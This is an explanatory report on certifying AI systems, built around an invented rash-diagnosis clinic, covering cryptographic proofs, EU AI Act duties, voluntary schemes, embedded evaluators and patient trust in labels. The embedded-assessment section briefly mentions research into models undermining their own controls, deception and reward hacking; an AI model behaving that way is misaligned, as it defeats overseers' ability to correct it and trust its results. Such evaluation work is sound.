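Bell and colleagues found a faster way to check the training of simpler models. Training such a model is like rolling a ball to the bottom of a bowl, and checking that the ball has reached the bottom is quicker than retracing its path. Their method checks the end point of each of a few training stages, along with the noise that the provider added. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, this cut the checking time from about 100 hours to 3 hours on a laptop. The guarantee depends on the training problem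 being shaped like a single bowl, which is not the case for neural networks.

| System | What the provider proves | What it has handled | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One person's result doesn't depend on a sensitive detail | About 130 parameters | Minutes |
| FairZK | Two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by no more than a stated amount | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
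| PANDA | One answer survives small changes to the input | 2.9 million parameters | About 5 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training met a stated epsilon | A classifier of small photos | About 100 hours, including training |

Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove that a large language model with 13 billion parameters gave a particular answer. Proving the answers for all 7,300 people in the error-gap test, one after another, would take 76 days.

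Trusted hardware may require less computation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that a secure processor monitor private training on ordinary graphics chips and produce evidence that the provider followed the method. The reported overhead is modest, but users would have to trust the processor's maker.

A valid proof can still mislead. Luck and colleagues examined nine proof schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to a provider that knows the test data in advance and builds a model to do well on it. In one demonstration, a model scored over 99% on the assessor's data but under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The remedy is for the provider to commit to the model before the assessor collects new test cases, and to produce the proof only after they are collected.

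This doesn't fully repair proofs of private training, because the provider still chooses the training data. If the provider included one patient's record many times, the stated epsilon would be too low for that patient. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could digitally sign their own record, so that a proof could rule out duplicates, but nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently.

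### Combining a test, a proof and a promise

Each of the nine schemes certifies only one property. In the provider's invented comparison, the ordinary version passed all 20 scenarios, while the first private version, with an epsilon of 1, passed only 16. A dishonest provider could submit the ordinary version for the dependability tests and the private one for the privacy proof. Both findings would be true, but no single model would have both properties. The assessor can prevent this by requiring the same commitment in every test and proof.

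Even when all the findings are about one model, no formula combines them into a single level of confidence. The dependability tests have at most a 5% chance of passing an unsafe assistant. A cryptographic proof has almost no chance of succeeding by luck, but it can be worthless if one of its assumptions is false. Nobody can calculate the probability that the provider will keep its promise to delete photos.

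The intersection-union principle still helps here. The certificate protects patients from a particular failure only as well as the check for that failure does. If a search of the provider's storage misses a hidden archive half the time, a provider with one could have up to a 50% chance of certification, however well its assistant reads rashes. Testing the assistant's dependability on another 100,000 photos wouldn't reduce that risk.

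The assessor should therefore report each finding in its own terms, along with the assumption most likely to be wrong, and spend any spare effort on the weakest check. Sometimes the assessor can use that effort to test part of a promise. Suppose the provider secretly keeps 5% of photos, chosen at random. If the assessor submits 59 decoys and searches for them after 30 days, the chance that the provider kept none of them is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This test of the deletion promise has an error rate like that of the other tests, provided the search would find any photo the provider had kept.

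### What a change invalidates

A change to the assistant may undo some findings and leave others intact.

| Change | Dangerous misses | Epsilon | Photo deletion | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cutoff for urgent appointments | Retest | Stands | Stands | Retest |
| Retraining on the same patients | Retest | Recalculate for both versions together | Stands | Retest |
| New storage supplier | Stands | Stands | Recheck | Stands |
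| Many patients switch to a new phone camera | Retest | Stands | Stands | Retest |
| An agent starts managing the appointment queue | Retest | Stands | Recheck | Retest |

A new cutoff doesn't change epsilon, because later changes to a differentially private model can't reveal more about its training data unless they use that data again. If the provider chose the cutoff by looking at the training patients' records, the assessor would have to count that as a further loss of privacy.

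Some discoveries affect certification even if the assistant doesn't change. If the provider learned that doctors had mislabelled some training photos, the measured error gap would still be valid, as long as the test labels came from someone else. But a proof of data-bias robustness that allowed for 50 wrong labels would not cover 80.

Retesting requires many new cases. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses test data that the provider has largely learned. A provider that released a new model every week would need more than 6 million urgent cases a year for the zero-failure test alone.

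Repeated attempts also create a risk that the intersection-union principle doesn't cover. Each unsafe version has up to a 5% chance of passing. If the provider submits 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten attempts, the assessor can limit the risk to 0.5% per attempt. The zero-failure test then needs 5,296 cases per cell instead of 2,995.

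The most practical remedy is to certify a few releases a year and freeze the model between them. The provider can test changes privately and submit only the version it wants to release. The certificate would include that version's commitment, and the provider could prove that a sample of recommendations came from the committed model. If a proof failed, the clinic would know it was no longer using the assistant the assessor had tested.

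## What existing certificates and laws attest

None of the main schemes in use in late 2026 would give the invented clinic the certificate it wants. Most examine how a company manages its AI or describes a system in its documents, and few require an outsider to run the system and count its mistakes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. The rash assistant would probably count as a medical device, and therefore as high-risk.

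The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. It must also consider its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under this rule, the developer of the US health-cost algorithm would have had to consider its use of past spending as a measure of illness.

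Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figure. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article treats faults and errors as robustness problems, and deliberate attacks, such as poisoned training data or altered inputs, as cybersecurity problems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the rules on both.

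*Article 9*, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose. A limit of 1 dangerous miss in 1,000 would qualify, but so would 1 in 50 if the provider could justify it.

Article 9 also requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another when they choose measures to reduce risk, and to find "an appropriate balance". If a provider had switched to private training, an assessor could use this rule to ask for a new measurement of the error gap. The article doesn't prescribe any such test, though, and a provider might argue that "balance" lets a strong result make up for a weak one. The next paragraph makes that harder to argue because it requires the remaining risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall risk, which works a little like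 a set of separate minimums.

The AI Act covers much less of the privacy commitment. Article 15 mentions attacks on confidentiality, which arguably include membership inference, but the Act leaves the handling of personal data mainly to existing data protection law. The rash assistant could pass its assessment under the Act even if its provider kept photos longer than promised.

### Who does the checking

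For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses itself, so a company that sells hiring software can complete the assessment without showing the software to anyone else. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor, and even their providers can choose self-assessment if they have fully applied the official standards. Under the European Union's *Annex VI*, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows compliance, and that its development process matches the documentation.

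Regulated products follow the procedure in their own safety law, with the AI requirements added. The rash assistant would probably need a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what such a body can examine:

1. It reviews the provider's quality management system and the system's technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and test data.
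3. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.
4. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

This order works reasonably well for dangerous misses, which an assessor can count without inspecting the model's internals, but badly for epsilon, because nobody can establish a differential privacy guarantee from outputs alone. To check one, a notified body would have to justify proceeding to the last step.

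If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The rash assistant's provider therefore couldn't make up for badly labelled training photos just by changing the cutoff for dark skin.

A notified body's certificate can last up to five years for a regulated product and four for an Annex III system, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The notified body can suspend or withdraw it sooner. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. Five years is a long time for software, so whether a certificate still describes the system in use depends heavily on which changes assessors treat as substantial.

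### Why these duties don't apply yet

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, explains that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment bodies.

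Systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the provider launched the rash assistant in July 2028 and never significantly changed its design, the assistant could stay outside these rules indefinitely. Freezing the model between assessments is good practice, but here it could also help a provider avoid assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

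### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The skin-tone records that an assessor needs to measure the error gap would very probably qualify.

The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers of all AI systems and models to use sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The new article does not oblige the newly included groups to look for bias. The Commission had proposed allowing the practice whenever it was "necessary". Lawmakers restored the tougher test of strict necessity, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

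The article sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
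- The provider records why it needed the data.

The ban on sharing could hinder an independent assessor, who probably counts as another party. Notified bodies have their own right to see test data, but an assessor hired by the clinic may not. The provider could do the calculation and hand over only the error counts, but the assessor would then have to trust the provider to count honestly. It would be better for the assessor to recruit volunteers and ask for their explicit consent, which is a separate basis for using such data under EU data protection law.

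Under the deletion rule, a provider may need to collect new skin-tone records to check its next version. The assessor should be testing new versions on new patients anyway, so this is less extra work than it seems.

### The missing technical standards

European standards, written by CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into instructions an engineer can follow. The European Commission checks whether a standard reflects the law and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard then gains a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

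The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and describes its requirements, which include documentation and control over the system's life cycle. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision. A provider can meet every requirement and still not know how many missed infections are too many.

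Other standards are still drafts. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, the committee responsible has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. The committee plans to publish its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, in January 2027, and the record-keeping part of its trustworthiness framework, *prEN 18229-1*, in May 2027. Its programme also includes standards on accuracy and robustness, bias, and dataset quality, which matter more for the three properties. If these are also late, providers will have to interpret "appropriate" for themselves.

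### Voluntary schemes

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 that companies can pay to be certified against. It requires a company to have an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits it uses to manage its AI work. The company must also assess how its AI could affect people and choose from a list of controls, including ones for data quality and testing. An auditor from a certification body interviews staff and samples the records.

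The standard sets no maximum error rate, epsilon or error gap, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. All three properties can come up, but only as things the company should have procedures for. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's work, so a buyer should check that the stated scope includes the product.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including validity and reliability, privacy, and fairness with harmful bias managed.

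NIST is unusually direct about trade-offs, warning that treating each characteristic separately won't make a system trustworthy and that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. The invented provider had this problem with its 5,000 records from patients with dark skin. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept and how to settle a conflict, as long as it does so openly. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended revising NIST's framework to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, so the framework's treatment of bias may change.

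Singapore's AI Verify comes closer to examining a model's behaviour. The government launched this testing framework and its free software in 2022, and a foundation now maintains it. A company answers questions about its processes under 11 principles and, for certain kinds of model, runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. The software works on models that sort or score images and tables of data, so it could test the core of the rash assistant. For data governance, the framework checks only the company's processes, so the company doesn't have to attack its own model to see what it reveals about patients. AI Verify also sets no pass mark, and its makers don't promise that a tested system will be safe or free of bias.

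The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), a German research institute, first published its AI assessment catalogue in German in 2021. The catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each dimension is rated by how much harm a failure could do. If the risk is more than low, the developer sets measurable targets, documents what it did to meet them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The last step is to compare the dimensions and weigh any conflicts between them.

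For the invented version trained on nine copies of each dark-skin record, the final step should show that narrowing the error gap weakened those patients' privacy, but only if the provider had recalculated epsilon after the fairness fix. The catalogue can't guarantee that recalculation, and it relies on a documented argument in which the developer proposes the targets. It is still the best existing model for the clinic's certificate because it covers all three properties and makes someone responsible for comparing them.

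### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In late 2026 two leading AI developers gave outsiders much closer access than a notified body normally gets. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive material but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

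OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an agreement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations will assess alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Each can publish its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Two of the four have described their assignments in some detail. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether an assessor found nothing wrong or wasn't allowed to look. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*,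 Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get employee-level access. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the pilot because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

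Neither company lists users' privacy or unequal errors between groups among the subjects of these assessments. The assessors examine part of dependability, mainly whether a model deceives people or escapes control. Assessors could settle some privacy questions, such as Mestre's about his "jumbotrons", if they had similar access to the training data and the logs of who had opened user files.

### The schemes compared

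| Scheme | What assessors examine | Who assesses | Threshold | Properties covered | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most Annex III uses | Quality system and documents | The provider | "Appropriate", with limits the provider sets | Dependability and biased data, little on privacy | The provider must consider them |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Quality system, documents and data, and the model as a last resort | Usually a notified body | As above | As above | As above, and the notified body can ask for evidence |
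| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | A certification body | The company's own criteria | All three, through procedures | No required test |
| NIST framework | Risk management | The company | None | All three | Discusses trade-offs and leaves them to the company |
| AI Verify | Processes, and some models' behaviour | Usually the company | No pass mark | Tests for robustness and fairness, process checks for data governance | No separate step |
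| Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue | The documented case for one AI application | The developer or an outside assessor | The developer's targets, which it must justify | All three | A final step compares the dimensions |
| Embedded assessors | Models, company tests and internal practices | Outside organisations | No pass mark announced | Part of dependability | None announced |

### Is it worth certifying a process?

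No test of a model can show a patient what the provider will do with their photo next month. An auditor can check that deletion runs automatically, that somebody reviews who has opened which files, and that staff report failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It adds that tests of the finished version couldn't have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

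A provider's processes also last longer than any one version of its assistant. Retraining the assistant makes its measured miss rate out of date, but a rule requiring a full retest before each release still protects patients. Auditing such rules costs far less than testing the assistant on hundreds of thousands of urgent cases, and one audit can cover every product a company makes.

The same process can produce both good and bad models. The invented provider built four versions of its assistant under the same management system, and only one met every requirement on the certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore have looked the same whichever version the provider released.

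Audits of a quality system can miss serious faults in the product, as happened with breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling its implants with unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system and made eight visits over about ten years, all announced in advance, but never had the implants inspected. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. The EU has since introduced unannounced audits for medical devices. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body must audit the quality system periodically, but retesting the AI system during those audits is optional.

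That case involved fraud, which most AI providers presumably don't commit. But an honest provider with mislabelled photos could pass the same kind of audit, because its records would be in order and its staff would believe what they told the auditor.

Standards bodies already treat management and product certification as different jobs. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* summarises a European technical report on assessing AI that lists testing, inspection and certification as separate activities and considers how the existing rules for bodies that certify products could apply to high-risk AI. Until product certificates are common, a clinic offered a management certificate should accept it as some evidence that the provider deletes photos and retests new versions. The clinic should then ask for the test results of the exact version on sale, including how many urgent rashes the assessor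 tested in each scenario, who labelled them and how many the assistant missed.

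## Whether users' trust follows the evidence

If the invented clinic passed those test results on to its patients, their trust, if justified, would rise or fall with the results. Researchers could check directly whether trust does this by making a real system better or worse, but they more often ask people about AI in general or vary what they tell people about an imaginary system. These studies can show which claims people respond to, but not whether people would notice if the claims were false.

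### Opinions about AI in general

In Ipsos' *AI Monitor*, a 2026 survey of 32 countries, 47% of people trusted that companies using AI would protect their data, and 55% trusted AI not to discriminate. Most used AI tools they did not always trust. These answers are hard to check against evidence because they cover every company and system at once, and only some of those deserve trust.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers a 2025 survey in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things with AI.

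| Expected result of government AI | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individuals | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People expected efficiency more than fairness or privacy, and 35% were not confident about any of the six qualities. The question was about future uses, so few respondents could have been judging a system they knew. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. That trust is a sensible basis for believing a privacy promise, but not for assuming that a model is unbiased, because an honest agency can still buy a biased one.

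### An experiment with 36,000 imaginary visits

The best evidence on patients comes from an experiment about a system much like the invented rash assistant. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a medical facility would photograph the rash, and an AI model would make an initial diagnosis.

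Each person compared six pairs of visits, for a total of 36,000 visits. The researchers randomly varied six features of each visit: the AI's performance, its training data, whether a clinician was present, and whether the AI had each of three kinds of approval. Respondents picked the visit they preferred in each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis, from 1 to 5. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025.

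| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner (GP) | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a GP | AI worse than a GP | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
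| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US medical centre | No such certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 points |
| Training data disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information about the data | No significant change |

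Each figure is an average over all the other features. For example, respondents chose roughly 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. The trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. The one notable difference was that GP-level performance raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, although the two affected choice almost equally.

Performance mattered most, which is encouraging, but respondents still preferred approved AIs when they already knew how well the AI performed. The effects of the three approvals add up to 30 points, so an AI that performs worse than a GP but has all three might be almost as popular as an unapproved one that outperforms specialists. That sum is only a rough guide, because the experiment did not measure how the features combine. Respondents may have had a good reason to value approval, as a check on whether the performance claim was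 true.

The local hospital's certificate had the least effect on trust, although a local test is the best way to find out whether a system works on that hospital's patients. Such a test could have helped the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis alarm. A clinician's presence may reassure patients more than it should. Bracic and colleagues note that clinicians have a limited ability to oversee medical AI.

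The respondents chose between imaginary visits, and the researchers told them everything they needed to know. Real patients seldom learn how an AI system performs or what data it was trained on, and may not know that their clinic uses one.

### Why did admitting to biased data cost nothing?

Respondents preferred representative data to no information, but they treated an admission of skewed data the same as no information. Perhaps people who were told nothing about the data already assumed it was skewed. The admission would then not have changed their minds, while news of representative data would have been better than they expected.

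Respondents may also not have understood why the make-up of the data would affect a diagnosis. If so, "representative" may simply have sounded good. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, reports experiments suggesting that people find this connection difficult. Participants saw examples of the photos used to train an AI system that recognised emotions. In some versions the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. Most participants noticed no bias in the photos, and tended to see it only when the system performed worse on Black faces. Bracic and colleagues, though, described the skew in words, so their respondents didn't have to spot it. About 13% mentioned data quality when explaining their first choice, so at least some were thinking about it.

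A third possibility is that opposite reactions cancelled out. Wealthy white men might have expected that the AI would suit them, while other people expected that it would not suit them. Men and women had similar preferences, which counts against this explanation for gender, but it could still hold for race and income.

The first explanation fits the results best, and researchers could easily test it by asking people what they assume about the data when they are told nothing about it. If it is right, patients are being reasonably cautious. If the second is right, a patient with dark skin could read a plain warning and not realise that it applied to them. Under either explanation, the invented provider would gain little by hiding skewed data, so a rule requiring disclosure should do it little harm.

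### Where privacy ranks

Bracic and colleagues did not test privacy. They didn't tell respondents who would keep the photo or for how long, so the results can't show how a promise to delete it would compare with FDA approval or a clinician.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Each patient compared 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

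| Change to the label | Chance of being trusted more | Chance of being preferred for use |
|---|---|---|
| Adding regulatory approval | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| High accuracy instead of low | +16.6 points | +14.9 points |
| Adding that a health care provider checks the results | +15.5 points | +17.9 points |
| Adding the benefit over usual care | +14.1 points | +15.6 points |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in, instead of unless they opt out | +9.0 points | +10.9 points |
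| Adding an endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 points | +9.0 points |
| External validation instead of internal | +2.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Proactive safety checks instead of reactive ones | No significant change | No significant change |

The approval and privacy comparisons are not alike, so they don't show that patients care about approval twice as much as privacy. Some labels left out approval, but every label had a privacy statement, and only the sharing rule changed. A label disclosing that heart data would be sold might have done far worse than either sharing rule tested. The researchers also suggest that phrases such as "deidentified data" may have made patients feel that basic protections were already in place. The instructions told patients that their own health care provider had recommended the device, which probably added to that impression.

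External validation means testing a system on people from outside the setting where it was developed. Information about it barely affected patients' trust, even though such testing can reveal problems that a developer's own tests miss. Patients found the labels easy to read, but a person can understand the term "external validation" without knowing why it matters.

Participants in an earlier experiment gave privacy and fairness equal weight. For *Artificial intelligence ethics by design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke surveyed 1,099 people in Germany in March 2021 about AI that looks for tax fraud. Each person rated eight versions of the system from 1 to 7. Every version either met or failed each of seven principles: explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and working without human supervision. Meeting the accountability principle raised the average rating by 0.80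 points. Fairness, privacy and security each added 0.66, accuracy 0.64, explainability 0.57 and working without supervision only 0.32.

People differed widely around these averages. The largest group, 31% of the sample, gave the version that met all seven principles an average of 6.3 and every other version about 2. Each of the other seven versions met exactly three principles, so nobody rated a system that met six. This group might have forgiven a single failure, so its ratings don't establish that it would support a certificate with separate minimums.

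Another 24% barely distinguished between the versions. That figure excludes 104 people who gave all eight versions the same rating, and including them would raise it to about 31%. Smaller groups cared mainly about privacy and security, about fairness and accuracy, or about keeping a human in control.

People also disagree about how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, found that support for algorithms designed to reduce gaps between groups fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. People gave equality more priority when the alternative produced large differences between groups. Democrats tended to favour equality and Republicans accuracy. A label that just calls a system "fair" therefore omits the size of the gap and the accuracy given up to reduce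 it, which many readers would want to know.

### Chatbots, emotional support and use without trust

People who already use AI for something personal might be better judges of privacy and bias than people imagining a clinic visit. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who had used chatbots for emotional support. They asked whether the chatbot seemed private, personalised, humanlike and biased, and how much people trusted and used it. They fitted a statistical model in which those impressions influence trust, and trust influences use.

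Perceived privacy had the strongest link with trust (a coefficient of 0.49). This means if two users differed by one standard deviation in how private they thought the chatbot was, but otherwise had the same impressions of it, the model would predict a difference of about half a standard deviation in their trust. The coefficients were 0.26 for personalisation, 0.15 for humanlikeness and −0.11 for perceived bias. When the researchers split the sample by region, perceived bias significantly reduced trust only in Italy and Spain.

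The study cannot show that better privacy causes more trust. Everyone answered only once, so liking and trusting a chatbot may instead lead people to assume that their conversations are safe. The privacy and trust scales may also partly measure the same feeling. The correlation measure used to check whether they were distinct was 0.82, just below the study's cutoff of 0.85, above which scales are considered too similar. The analysis also covered only users, so it left out anyone whose privacy worries had kept them away.

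Even a proven causal link would concern privacy as users perceive it. Nobody checked what the chatbots' providers did with the conversations.

Among people without a college degree and people aged 45 or over, those who trusted the chatbot more did not use it significantly more, once the model accounted for the benefits they saw in it. The same seemed true of people who placed themselves low on the social ladder, though the researchers call that result exploratory. They describe these groups as bypassing trust, meaning that how much people trust a chatbot doesn't help predict how often they use it, not that they distrust it.

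The invented clinic should therefore not treat heavy use of its assistant as a sign of trust. A patient may use it because the phone line has a two-hour wait. Patients with the fewest alternatives may be the least able to stop using a system they doubt, so the clinic has to protect them by making the system good, whatever they think of it.

### How labels create trust

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased people's trust in it and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data security, but that doubts about a model's performance were harder to settle. The reassurance about privacy is a little worrying, because few existing certificates involve checking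 whether a provider really deletes people's data.

Zhu and colleagues also showed patients labels one at a time. Adding regulatory approval to a label roughly doubled the odds that a patient would give a higher rating to the statement that the label contained all the information they needed. It also cut the odds of a stronger wish for a second opinion by 37%, and adding that a health care provider checks the results cut them by 25%. Wanting a second opinion less is reasonable if the approval and the checking are thorough. If the provider only glances at the results, the label makes patients less inclined to seek a real safeguard because they are relying on a check that hardly takes place.

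A detail can increase users' trust in an answer even when it is no evidence that the answer is correct. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment in which 4,927 US adults read answers to questions on topics such as vaccines and gun control. People trusted AI-generated answers more when the answers included reference links, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The links had a larger effect on people with less education. Survey respondents have little reason to check a link, and somebody with a real medical worry might look harder, but a clinic shouldn't assume that its patients will.

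When the researchers coloured parts of an answer to show how confident the AI was, people trusted the answer less, even where the colour indicated high confidence. A company that judged its labels only by how much users trusted the answers would keep the links and drop the colours.

These experiments suggest how one good fact about a system can lead people to trust its other properties. A patient who sees "FDA approved" may conclude that somebody has checked everything, including what happens to the photo. The evidence for this is still indirect, because Zhu and colleagues asked about trust in the device as a whole and can't show whether approval made patients more confident about privacy in particular.

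People can withdraw the extra trust they have given an AI system if they see it fail. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (2023), an experiment with 430 people, Chen and Sundar found that signs of careful labelling made training data seem more credible, which in turn raised trust in the system, but not when the system showed racial bias in its results. A clinic's patients are less able to notice such bias than those participants were, because each patient sees only their own recommendation.

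### What to put on a label

The clinic's label should give each property its own line, with a result that a patient can use. An overall seal or score would encourage patients to carry trust from one property to another. Epsilon can stay in the full report, since few patients could do anything with it. For the invented assistant, the label might look like this:

| Patient's question | Answer on the invented label |
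|---|---|
| Could it miss something urgent? | In each of 20 kinds of situation we tested, it missed fewer than 1 urgent rash in 1,000. |
| Does it work as well on dark skin? | Not quite. About 9 more people in every 1,000 get a wrong recommendation if they have dark skin. |
| Who keeps my photo? | The company that runs the assistant. It deletes photos after 30 days, unless a court orders it to keep them. |
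| What don't you know? | We have not tested it on children. |
| Who checked this? | An independent assessor tested this version. The full report gives the date and the results. |
| What if I disagree with the answer? | Call the clinic and ask for a nurse. You don't need to give a reason. |

The second answer gives a consequence instead of describing the training data. A patient who doesn't know what "unrepresentative data" means can still understand what nine more wrong recommendations would mean. If the assessor had not checked the deletion promise, the third answer would need to say so, in type as large as that used for the good news.

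Clear wording will not help all patients equally. In the smartwatch experiment, high accuracy raised the chance of trust by 22 points among patients who found health information easy to read and by 11 points among those who found it harder. About 78% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the clinic's own patients might respond less than these figures suggest. Having a nurse explain the label may help some of them more than editing it again.

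The clinic should test the label before using it. It could show separate groups of volunteers versions that differ by one line, and ask each group separate questions about missed rashes, unequal errors and privacy. If a worse miss rate lowered confidence about missed rashes but not about photo deletion, the label would be working. If adding an approval stamp made people more confident about deletion, that added confidence would be unwarranted. About 385 volunteers per version would give the clinic an 80% chance of detecting a fall in confidence from 50% to 40%. Some volunteers should see a label with bad results on every line. If they were just as willing to rely on the assistant as everyone else, the clinic would have to protect its patients another way, such as having a nurse check each routine recommendation.
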